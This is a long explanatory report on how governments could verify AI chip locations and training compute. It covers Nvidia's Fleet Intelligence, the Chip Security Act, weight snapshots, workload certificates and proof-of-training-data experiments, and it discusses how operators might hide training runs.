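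In September 2026, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a cost-benefit analysis of timing and physical inspection, the two methods it considers best. It found timing more cost-effective and concluded that a timing system with a few inspections would probably be most effective. IAPS likewise suggests using delay checks first, then sending inspectors or requesting video when something looks wrong.

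This seems sensible for export controls, where the agency has too few staff and most smugglers are private traders. A treaty would probably need a larger share of inspections, because a state has the means to extract keys and a reason to keep spare chips in storage. Inspectors could also visit some sites chosen at random. If they went only where the timing system raised an alarm, they would never visit an operator who had fooled it.

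### What Nvidia has deployed

The most widely used system of this kind is Nvidia's. TRT World reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had privately demonstrated a location feature that used confidential computing and the communication delay to its servers. Customers were to install it themselves as an optional update. Nvidia presented the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, mainly as a way for data centre operators to monitor the health of their machines.

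Fleet Intelligence uses an open-source program on the customer's servers to collect readings from the GPUs and send them to a cloud service run by Nvidia. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool became generally available in May 2026 and supports three generations of chips, Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It adds cryptographic attestation only for the two newer generations. The tool therefore gives an inspector weaker evidence of an H100's identity, even though the chip can sign a report.

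At launch, any operator could decline to use Nvidia's monitoring software. For this reason Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it would do much against smuggling. Nvidia has since made it harder to refuse in Southeast Asia. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a Bloomberg report that cloud companies there had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. Elsewhere the tool was still voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used it.

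On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they can show US Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* adds that the company will also visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there. According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia has not said when the requirement takes effect or how the audits will verify location. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing.

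Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs, about as many as one very large training run uses. The company has sold millions of data centre GPUs since it introduced the H100 in 2022. If 5 million of them are in use, which is probably an underestimate, the tool covers about 2 per cent. Its share of all AI chips is smaller because Google, Huawei and others make their own. The covered chips are also unlikely to be a representative sample. Until the recent requirements, they belonged to customers who had chosen to install the tool, and an operator with something to hide had good reason not to install it.

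Even so, Fleet Intelligence is important evidence about whether location checks are feasible. A few years ago, a tool that could report a chip's location was only a proposal, and Nvidia has now built and distributed one. Nobody outside the company has published a test of how well it works when the operator tries to mislead it.

### The Chip Security Act

American law may soon require something similar. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, sponsored a version in the House. As introduced, the bill would give companies 180 days to equip advanced AI chips with a "chip security mechanism" before export. Companies would also have to tell the government about credible evidence that a chip had been diverted or tampered with.

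The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), which cites IEEE Spectrum. By November it was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to include it in the final text that the two chambers were negotiating. He was the last lawmaker who had to consent, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act was not yet law because Congress had not passed the defence bill, although it has passed one every year for half a century.

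If the bill becomes law, it may change less than its supporters hope, because it does not specify a method. Infobae, drawing on MIT Technology Review, says a company could comply through site inspections, sworn statements or chips that signal their own position. Smugglers already falsify evidence like sworn statements, so the law's effect will depend heavily on which methods the Commerce Department accepts.

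Chipmakers have opposed the bill, arguing that the technology is not ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. In an earlier letter, trade associations had asked for a full technical review before Congress legislated.

Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, says Nvidia told him something different in private. He told MIT Technology Review, as relayed by Infobae, that company representatives said in technical discussions that of course they could do it, but that they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster is not neutral, since he is sponsoring the bill, but independent experts supported his technical claims in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that backs the bill, also quotes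 Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

Fleet Intelligence has largely shown that location checks are feasible. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool can show which country a chip is in, and the company now proposes to rely on it for government audits. The objection that such checks are "untested" still has some merit, because a system that works for willing customers may perform much worse with unwilling ones, and nobody knows how many false alarms a system covering millions of chips would produce. But the campaign group fairly replies that the associations want proof at global scale before there is a law that would bring about the first deployment at that scale.

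AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that even an imperfect check could give enforcement officers an early sign of suspicious activity and raise a smuggler's risk of getting caught. A system that catches half of all diverted chips would be well worth having for anti-smuggling work. It would be much less useful for enforcing a treaty limit on training, because the chips it missed might be enough for a forbidden run.

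### The back-door dispute

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20, a less powerful chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. A back door is a hidden means of getting into a system or controlling it, and a government would worry about one in chips that run its industry. Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors or "kill switches" and argued that both would be a bad idea.

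The regulator's complaint combines two different capabilities, locating a chip and disabling it remotely. A location check requires the chip to sign a number and return it promptly, which doesn't let the landmark control the chip or access its data. Transformer notes that neither delay-based checks nor the Chip Security Act require a kill switch. Fleet Intelligence can read from a GPU but cannot disable it, and customers can examine the program's source code.

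China still has some reason to be suspicious. Much of the software and firmware around the chip is closed, so a buyer has to trust Nvidia's claim that it contains nothing else. American politicians have also proposed what the regulator fears. Foster's plan in 2025 included preventing unlicensed chips from starting up, and he has announced that in 2027 he will propose requiring every advanced chip to verify a licence before it connects. Whoever issued those licences could switch off a foreign data centre by refusing to renew them.

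The bill could defeat its own purpose if foreign buyers come to see American chips as tools of American surveillance. Some would buy from Huawei instead, and the US would have no influence over those chips. Transformer reports this argument against the bill, but notes that Huawei is still far behind in quality and scale. The dispute suggests that an agreement between rivals should keep location checks strictly separate from any power to disable chips, and should let each side run its own landmarks. A state might accept a rival's clock in its data centre if it could be sure that the device did nothing except keep time.

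### Silent chips and remote users

A chip can reply only when it has power and a network connection. IAPS notes that delay checks give little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, when much of the smuggling happens. A chip that goes missing between the port and the data centre has never replied to a landmark, so the verifier has no change to notice until the chip's first reply is overdue.

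A missing reply is also hard to interpret. The chip may have failed, it may be a spare, a firewall may be blocking the message, or someone may have moved the chip to a secret site. Suppose 5 per cent of the chips in a register of 100,000 H100s do not reply. The missing replies would not show whether those 5,000 chips were all broken or were all working together somewhere, in which case they could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 58 days.

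Rules can make a chip's failure to respond more informative. A verifier could require each chip to answer at least once a month and treat a missed deadline as grounds for a visit, at which the owner would have to produce the chip, working or not. Inspectors would be looking for particular serial numbers, which is far easier than searching for an unknown data centre. CNAS makes the related point that location checks could identify which chips had been smuggled and which exporters had sold them. The burden on honest operators would depend on how often their chips fail and how many spares they keep.

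A chip that answers from the right place with a valid signature may still be doing forbidden work. The timing test gives the same result whether the chip is training a model, serving customers or sitting idle. It also doesn't show who is using the chip, so all the chips in a data centre could pass a location check every day while a remote customer rents them for a training run.

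## From attested chips to evidence of a training run

A verifier with a complete register and a valid report from every chip on it knows which chips the operator owns, roughly where they are and which firmware they run. It still cannot tell whether anyone has used them to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. Proposals for detecting such training add a log of each chip's work, a count of its operations, or a separate device that monitors its traffic. Most still need attestation to show that the firmware doing the logging is the approved version.

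### Weight snapshots

Shavit proposed the best-known of these designs in 2023 but did not build it. It relies on chips having to hold a model's current weights in memory to train it. Each chip in a large run holds one portion of the weights, called a shard, with millions or billions of numbers that change at every step. Two different runs would practically never produce the same shard, so a copy of a shard works as a fingerprint of the run at that moment.

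At random moments, the chip's firmware takes the fingerprint by pausing the chip, copying the shard to the server's storage and hashing it. The operator keeps the copy. The hash can stay on the chip in memory that only the firmware can write to, or the chip can sign the hash, send it to a server the verifier trusts, and resume work only when that server confirms receipt. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew it in advance could put something else in memory. The manufacturer also has to refuse to sign firmware that takes no snapshots, and the chip has to reject any such firmware that the manufacturer signed in the past.

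The verifier cannot tell the size of a run from a hash, so the operator has to keep a training transcript for each run and identify which transcript matches each hash. A transcript consists of the data, hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each correction) and intermediate weights that together describe the run. The verifier at first receives only hashes of the transcript, and the two sides later check the contents on a computer cluster they both trust. If the transcript is genuine, the verifier can work out the training compute from it, but establishing that it is genuine is a separate problem with no proven solution. Small runs need transcripts too, because the verifier cannot tell from a single shard whether it came from a small model or a huge one.

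Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips, to catch an operator who reports nothing from the chips in a forbidden run. They confirm each chip's serial number, which shows that the operator still has it. They also compare the stored hashes with those the operator reported and look for signs of tampering. An operator who does not want foreign inspectors in its data centre could remove the storage from the servers and send them to a neutral site.

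Taking snapshots interrupts training. In Shavit's worked examples, each chip takes an average of 0.1 snapshots a day. On 10,000 chips that makes 1,000 a day, or one every 86 seconds, and because the chips work in step, one paused chip can hold up all the others. He doesn't say how long a pause lasts, but if it were one second, the run would lose about 1.2 per cent of its time on 10,000 chips and about 12 per cent on 100,000. Chips in larger clusters would therefore need to take snapshots less often.

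The firmware also has to find the weights, which different programs store in different parts of memory. The operator could name the location and hand over the compiled program as evidence, or get each program approved before the chip will run it. A bigger problem is that AI chips also do unrelated work such as climate modelling, and Shavit sees no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish it from AI work. Until somebody finds one, he would exempt some chips from taking snapshots, so the guarantee would cover only the chips that the operator agrees to have monitored. This is a big concession, because a tenth of a stock of 100,000 H100s would be enough for the 29-day run.

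### How many chips to inspect

Shavit gives a formula for the size of the sample:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × Tm/T

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | To be found |
| p | Desired chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
| H | Size of the run, in FLOP | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |
| a | FLOP one chip performs in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ (an H100 at full speed) |
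| T | Length of the run, in days | 30 |
| C | Chips the operator owns | 100,000 |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| Tm | Length of the monitoring period, in days | 30 |

The example run, just below the European threshold, takes H/a, or about 115,000 chip-days, so finishing in 30 days requires some 3,800 chips, 3.8 per cent of the operator's stock. Each chip in the run takes three snapshots a month on average. Because the timing is random, the chance that a chip takes none is e⁻³, or 5 per cent. A chip picked at random from the stock therefore has a 3.6 per cent chance of holding evidence of the run. The remaining calculation is the same as for finding altered chips in a sample. About 62 inspections give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one such chip, which works out to roughly 760 inspections a year. Shavit's own table has 771, probably because he used a common approximation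 for the logarithm.

Larger runs take fewer inspections to catch. A run ten times the size needs ten times as many chips to finish in the same month, so each inspection is ten times as likely to land on one of them. For the same 100,000 chips, the table lists about 24,300 inspections a year to catch a run the size of GPT-3's, but only 60 for a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An operator gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because those chips then face more rounds of inspection. Shavit calculates that even stretching a run to 100 times its length lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent.

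His assumption of full utilisation favours the operator. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run would occupy two and a half times as many chips, and 24 inspections a month would be enough. But the guarantee applies only to runs of at least 2H, because a snapshot taken before the run passes H shows nothing forbidden. To catch runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, a verifier has to set H at half that, which raises the sample to about 125 chips a month.

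By the same formula, chips can pause less often if there are more inspections. With one snapshot per chip every 100 days instead of every ten, the original example needs 231 inspections a month instead of 62. The operator's chips would pause a tenth as often, with less than four times as many inspections, which looks like a good trade for a very large cluster.

Shavit estimates that a worldwide system would need about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. He assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a 90 per cent chance of detecting any run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. This requires about 232,000 inspections a year, and he expects each inspector to carry out 1,000, or about four per working day. The estimate treats the whole world as a single operator, so it covers a run that uses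 a few chips from each of several companies.

The number is useful mainly as an order-of-magnitude estimate. It grows in proportion to the world's computing power, and it leaves out the people who would check transcripts and maintain the register. However, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would reduce it to about 23.

### Workload certificates

Snapshots let a verifier work out afterwards what a chip was doing. Baker and colleagues outline a more direct method, in which the chips sign a record of each job, called a workload certificate. When the operator loads a job, it must state whether the job is training or inference, and which parts of memory will hold the weights, the training data and any user data. The system software, which the operator cannot replace without leaving evidence, checks this statement against the program's code and how data moves while it runs. During training, for example,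 the chips regularly exchange and combine their corrections to the weights, so whatever the operator labelled as weights should appear in those exchanges. The software then signs either its conclusion or a log that the verifier can analyse later.

Unlike the hash in an ordinary attestation report, a certificate could cover what the program actually did after start-up. It would be worth little, though, if the operator could throw away the inconvenient ones. Baker and colleagues suggest four ways to expose a missing certificate:

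- The chip keeps a permanent count. If the count is 412 and the operator hands over 409 certificates, three are missing.
- The chip holds the certificates in ordinary memory and proves that it has not lost power since it issued them.
- The verifier adds up the chip-hours on the certificates and compares the sum with the chips' total working time.
- The chip loses some of its functions unless it receives regular confirmation that its certificates have arrived.

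The last method lets whoever sends the confirmations disable the chip, which is the power China's regulator feared in the dispute over the H20. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version in which a few of the operator's own chips send the confirmations and the verifier only watches.

A limited form of workload certificate already exists as open-source software, but no existing version could withstand a determined operator. An operator could disguise weights as harmless data, so a verifier cannot assume that whatever leaves the cluster is the trained model. The method also depends entirely on the chip's security features, and manufacturers usually cannot repair flaws in hardware they have already sold. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

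### Counting operations

A simpler idea is to have each chip count its own operations. According to Ansari, the H100 already contains counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses and traffic on its links. Reusing them would be the cheapest option, but he considers it the weakest against a dishonest operator, because Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and firmware can access them.

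Ansari also describes a sturdier design by James Petrie, which would scatter about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use about 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Each holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the block shuts down the part of the chip it controls, so this design also both measures use and limits it.

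Even a counter that no one has tampered with does not measure training compute exactly. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later. If it repeats the whole prediction step, the chip performs eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, so the count is a third higher than the usual formula gives.

The more serious limitation is that a legal threshold applies to the total compute used to train a model, but a counter records only the operations of one chip. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP spread over 100,000 H100s needs only 10²⁰ operations from each chip, which takes about three days at 40 per cent utilisation. After 90 days at that rate, each counter would read about 3 × 10²¹. That reading could come from 30 such runs, one run 30 times as large, or three months of running models for customers.

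### Watching the chip from outside

A counter inside an AI chip is only as trustworthy as the chip. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would move the checking to a separate processor. *Part II* of a three-part study for the British research agency ARIA (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that monitors the AI chip's work and checks it against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure that protects the hardware from tampering. The processor's design would be open source so that both sides could inspect it, and the operator would not have to reveal its code or data to any person.

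A design with stronger guarantees places the guarantee processor directly in the path of the AI chip's data, so the verifier does not have to trust what happens inside the chip. A company other than the chipmaker might be able to build this by modifying the component that connects the chip to the network. The guarantee processors could also authenticate one another and exchange encrypted messages, so in principle they could count the operations of one run across many chips, which separate counters cannot do.

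The enclosure can be fairly simple if the verifier only wants to check past work, because it just has to ensure that tampering with many devices would leave visible evidence. A promise about future work is harder to guarantee because a state might break it openly. The enclosure would therefore have to disable the chip permanently before anyone could bypass the checks.

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the big data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. Building it into the AI chip or its circuit board would give the best security but miss that date. They estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to change their designs, and that older chips would remain useful for leading models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a chipmaker starts. Add-on devices would be quicker and could work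 with existing chips, but they might be easier for an attacker to separate from the chip. Their rough guess is that operators might tolerate an extra cost of 1 or 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent with high-level support.

A network tap is a more modest device that copies some of the data passing between parts of a cluster. Baker and colleagues think tapping individual chips would be very difficult, because it means modifying links that carry terabytes a second, some of them proprietary. Connections between servers are more standardised and carry about 100 gigabytes a second. A single tap on one would still fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so taps would have to keep a small random sample or analyse the data as it passes.

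The main obstacle is determining whether the sampled traffic could have come only from the declared program. The verifier could predict the traffic from the program's code and compare, or try to reconstruct the program from the traffic, but Baker and colleagues call this an unsolved problem. They also point out that confidential computing may encrypt the traffic, making it unreadable to a tap. The operator would then have to release the keys to hardware under its own supervision or turn the encryption off for normal work. A verifier therefore cannot assume that protections will reinforce each other when combined.

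The operator has worries too, because a device that reads its internal traffic would be well suited to espionage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, open design, and that the operator scan the devices, take some apart, and physically limit how much data they can send out.

### How close these methods are to use

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware-related methods on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" methods have working systems or functional prototypes, and "near-term" methods need only further engineering. Methods rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototypes, and "speculative" methods are concepts with no clear route to a product.

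| Method | Rating |
|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres in person | Currently deployable |
| Cloud providers' billing and usage records | Currently deployable |
| Chip register | Near-term |
| Location checks by timing, in software | Near-term |
| Attesting a whole workload, to a standard fit for regulation | Requires R&D |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Weight snapshots with training transcripts | Requires R&D |
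| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Runs that start only with several parties' keys | Speculative |

Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work, without new tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Part of his reasoning is that confidential computing on GPUs does not yet support multi-GPU jobs. This is already out of date, because Asad and Grunseid have measured its overhead in training on eight Blackwell chips. Their result does not overturn the rating, since eight chips are far fewer than 10,000.

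The methods a treaty would need most are also the least developed. For on-chip counting, Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the new chips, which would then take another four years to become widespread enough. If work had begun when his paper appeared, the counters would be in general use between late 2031 and early 2034. He worries that governments will be able to insist on such features for only about that long, while few companies make advanced chips.

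### Making the totals add up

Compute accounting means checking that all declared work adds up to what the chips could have done or actually did. It needs no new chip if the verifier can count the chips and confirm the declared jobs, but it has to be very precise.

A site with 100,000 H100s accumulates 18 million chip-days over 180 days. If the verifier can match 90 per cent of them to declared work, the remaining 1.8 million chip-days, at 40 per cent utilisation, amount to about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the European threshold. To rule out a single undeclared run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the verifier would have to explain 98.4 per cent of the chip-days. An honest operator could probably miss that mark because of broken chips, idle time between jobs and work repeated after crashes. For a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, explaining 84 per cent would be enough, which seems much more realistic.

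The calculation is harder because utilisation varies. Baker and colleagues report that a chip may achieve anything from less than 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of its peak, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. A declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 289,000 chip-days at 40 per cent utilisation but only 231,000 at 50 per cent. If the verifier assumes 40 per cent and the operator achieves 50, the operator has 58,000 chip-days to use undetected, enough for another 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the verifier assumes 50 per cent and an honest operator achieves only 40, the extra 58,000 chip-days look like a hidden run.

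Baker and colleagues consider three ways to handle this. The verifier can assume that every declared job ran as efficiently as possible and ask about the time left over, which catches more hidden work but raises more false alarms. It can estimate the number of operations performed from measurements such as power draw. Or it can check whether each chip's measured behaviour over time fits the declared job. They suggest using the last method to support the first, since a software change that makes a job unexpectedly efficient may also alter the chip's physical behaviour.

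The accounts also work only if the declared jobs are real, since an operator who can invent a convincing job can use it to explain any amount of missing time. Accounting therefore depends on the same transcripts as weight snapshots do.

### Which chips worked together

Because thresholds apply to a model, a verifier has to know which chips contributed to the same run. Two groups of 5,000 chips might each train a separate model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the European threshold, or jointly train one model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above it. Every chip's report and operation count could be identical in both cases.

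The existing proposals mostly address this in passing. Snapshots would give indirect evidence, since shards from different chips that fit the same transcript must belong to the same run. Baker and colleagues suggest that the main processor in a cluster could list the identities of all its chips in each workload certificate. Alternatively, every chip could work only with chips that have a certificate signed by the verifier, so that an unmonitored chip could not join unnoticed. Encryption or repeated challenges would then confirm that the group stayed the same. Shavit puts checking afterwards how a data centre had connected its chips outside the scope of his paper.

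*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a program that maps the layout inside a single GPU, so it is less relevant to tracking training runs than its title suggests. An ordinary cloud customer can run the program, which measures how long each processing unit takes to reach different regions of the GPU's memory. The small differences form a pattern that depends on the physical chip. The program condenses this pattern into a short certificate that anyone can check without a GPU.

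Alpay and Alpay tested the method on five rented GPUs. During six hours at full load, the pattern on one of them typically varied by only 0.09 clock cycles. The measurements also revealed the type of chip. Nvidia's B200, for example, consists of two pieces of silicon in one package, and reaching memory on the other piece took 30 cycles longer. The method distinguished two GPUs with 100 per cent accuracy, but they were different products, which are much easier to tell apart than two H100s. For that harder case, Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research.

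Much like the fingerprints that Tee and Happel proposed, the certificate could help a verifier confirm that a chip is the one in the register when the manufacturer's keys are unavailable or suspect. It does not show whether the chip exchanged data with other chips, so it cannot establish that 10,000 chips formed one cluster. Alpay and Alpay say that the method is not tamper-proof, and an operator can refuse to run the program.

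### Totals or individual jobs

These difficulties have led to the argument that compute totals are too coarse and that a verifier has to record each job separately. Over 180 days at 40 per cent utilisation, the site with 100,000 H100s performs about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The operator could have used that on one model at 60 times the European threshold, on 100 models below it, or on serving customers. Rules about training data or safety tests depend even more on the individual job, because a total doesn't show what data a model was trained on. Baker and colleagues therefore see much of the problem, whatever the rule, as identifying which models, data and code the operator used.

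Capturing every job may impose more overhead than operators will tolerate. Shavit lists three sources of ongoing overhead: pausing for snapshots, storing transcripts (a single set of intermediate weights can take up terabytes), and the computing needed to check them. He expects all three to grow in line with the operator's total compute. An overhead of 1 per cent would be much easier to accept than one of 20 per cent, and he cites research on arms control suggesting that the strictest verification can make states less likely to comply. He would like rough, low-overhead tests that trigger the more demanding ones only when something looks wrong.

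Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends largely on the size of the site. Even at full speed with 16-bit numbers, 500 H100s cannot reach 10²⁵ FLOP in six months, so the verifier of an isolated site that size needs only the chip count. At a site with 100,000 chips, the count rules out almost nothing, and the verifier seems to need records of individual jobs. It could limit the work by asking for full transcripts only for jobs above a certain size, perhaps a hundredth of the legal threshold, and rerunning parts of a random few. It would still need some evidence that the many smaller jobs were separate and not pieces of a single large run.

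## Records of how a model was trained

Weight snapshots and compute accounting both rely on documents the operator supplies about its training runs. These provenance records range from a signed list of files to a complete account of a run, which lets a verifier repeat part of it. Developers already use the simplest kind, but researchers have tested the more informative kinds only on small models.

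### Signed files and signed statements

The most basic record shows that nobody has changed a model since its developer released it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for this record from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The developer hashes every file in the model, including the weights and configuration, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. Anyone who downloads the model can hash the files again, compare the results with the manifest, and check the signature. Nvidia reports that it signs each model version in this format.

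A valid signature proves that the holder of the key vouched for exactly these files, but not how the developer made them. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can have the same kind of signature as one trained with a thousandth of that.

A developer can also sign a statement about the model's history, for example that it fine-tuned the model with hash A on the dataset with hash B and obtained the model with hash C. Maruseac and colleagues say that the groups behind the format want to add fields for training data sources and the hardware used. If investigators later find a different dataset on the developer's servers, they can show a court that it signed a false statement. But the developer could sign the same statement about three unrelated files, because the hashes don't show that A and B produced C. The statement is about as reliable as a signed tax return, so it is useful to a domestic regulator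 but much less useful to a rival state.

| Record | What a verifier can check | What remains the signer's word |
|---|---|---|
| Signed hashes of the model files | Who released the files, and that they are unchanged | Everything about the training |
| Signed statement of parent model and data | Who made the claim, and about which files | Whether the claim is true |
| Training transcript | Whether repeating part of the run gives the reported weights | The parts that nobody repeats, and whether other runs took place |

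### Why a false transcript can look valid

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, write the transcript that weight snapshots depend on as

T = {D, M, W}

D is the training data. M is the hyperparameters, which here means everything else needed to repeat the run, such as the model's design, the random seeds and possibly the software and hardware versions. W is the series of saved weights, called checkpoints, from the starting weights W₀ to the finished model's weights W*. Developers of large models routinely save checkpoints anyway.

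Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *ReplayAudit* that restarting a run in the middle requires a checkpoint containing the weights, the running averages that the training software keeps for each weight, the run's place in the data and the state of the random-number generator. With the weights alone, an honest rerun could diverge from the original.

The central problem is that an operator can write a false transcript that looks valid. Suppose it trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wants to declare only 9 × 10²⁴. The transcript has to end in the model's real weights, but the operator can invent a plausible shorter history that leads to them. Choi and colleagues give a crude example, in which the transcript lists the finished weights as the starting ones. Earlier research found subtler methods that involve choosing convenient starting weights or data. Comparing hashes would not expose any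 of these methods, because a hash of an invented checkpoint is as valid as a hash of a real one.

A verifier therefore has to establish that each checkpoint came from training the previous one on the stated data, which Choi and colleagues call faithfulness. The verifier must also establish that the operator had no feasible way to find different data that would produce the same weights through actual training, which they call uniqueness.

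### Repeating parts of a run

Repeating every run in full would be far too expensive. Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing so would need to spend as much on compute as all AI developers combined. Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, repeats only selected segments:

1. The operator saves checkpoints during training and commits to the transcript, for example by handing over its hashes.
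2. The verifier then chooses some segments, at random or because they look odd.
3. For each one, it loads the checkpoint at the start, trains on the listed data and compares its result with the operator's next checkpoint.

The comparison allows for small differences. If Ŵᵢ is the verifier's result and Wᵢ the operator's, the error is

e = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. The top line measures the disagreement and the bottom line how far the segment moved the weights. If training moved them by 10 units and the two results are 0.2 apart, the error is 2 per cent. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below an agreed tolerance.

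The operator has to commit before it learns which segments the verifier will check, or it could prepare only those. The chance of picking a false step is calculated in the same way as the chance of finding altered chips in a sample. Xia and colleagues calculate that ten checks across 200 steps have a 5 per cent chance of finding a false step if there is only one, and a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one if there are ten. These odds are poor for finding a single planted example, but compute is harder to hide in a few steps. If a fifth of the steps were false, ten checks would find at least one about 90 per cent of the time.

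Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning to settle who owns a model, so it only had to resist cheaters who used less compute than the original run. Anyone willing to use more could train their own model. But a state hiding a forbidden run might be willing to use more. Choi and colleagues designed proof-of-training-data to resist any operator with feasible resources.

### The 2023 experiments

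Choi and colleagues proposed two additions to proof-of-learning. In the first, which addresses uniqueness, the operator hashes its whole dataset, adds a random number of its choice, and uses the result as the seed that generates both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data would change both completely, so an operator that already has the finished weights cannot adjust the data to create a convenient training path to them.

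The second addition is a low-compute test of whether the transcript is true. A language model predicts text slightly better just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. If the transcript is true, the advantage for each portion of data should normally be greatest at the first checkpoint after the model trains on it. The verifier can look for this pattern by running the saved models on 1 per cent of the data, without retraining. According to Choi and colleagues, their new tests take 1.3 per cent of the original training compute.

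They tried these methods on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, saving 18 checkpoints. They also found the memorisation pattern in published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, for models with up to 1 billion parameters. Then they simulated several kinds of false transcript.

| False transcript | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Two different runs joined together | A jump in the weights, and no sign of the earlier data after it |
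| Invented checkpoints between real ones | The memorisation test |
| Less training than claimed | The memorisation test, even with small amounts missing |
| Extra data that the operator did not declare | An unusually large change in the weights, then a rerun of that segment |

The last row matters most for tracking, because an operator near a compute limit wants to hide extra training. The memorisation test cannot detect this, since the verifier has no copy of the undeclared data. Rerunning the segment detected extra data when it came to 5 per cent from a different source or 50 per cent from the same source. Choi and colleagues concede that they would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. An operator could hide a back door or some forbidden text this way, but very little compute. Adding 50 per cent more data to one of 18 equal segments lengthens the whole run by less than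 3 per cent.

The experiments were tiny by current standards. The GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 1.5 million times below the European threshold. The seed method requires the data to exist before training starts, so it does not work for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own examples. This gap is more serious now than it was in 2023. The verifier also needs access to the data and weights, and hardware that can repeat the segments it checks. Choi and colleagues called their methods an opening proposal and did not claim to have proved them secure.

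### Why honest runs disagree

These checks need a tolerance because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then does the same with the second 4 and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the chip, the software and how many inputs the chip handles together. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking inference, identifies this as a major reason honest reruns disagree.

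Small differences grow during training. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites research by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one bit of the starting weights led to a very different final model. A verifier who repeated a whole run could therefore get a different model even if the operator was honest. Starting each rerun from a saved checkpoint keeps the differences small, but the operator must then store many checkpoints.

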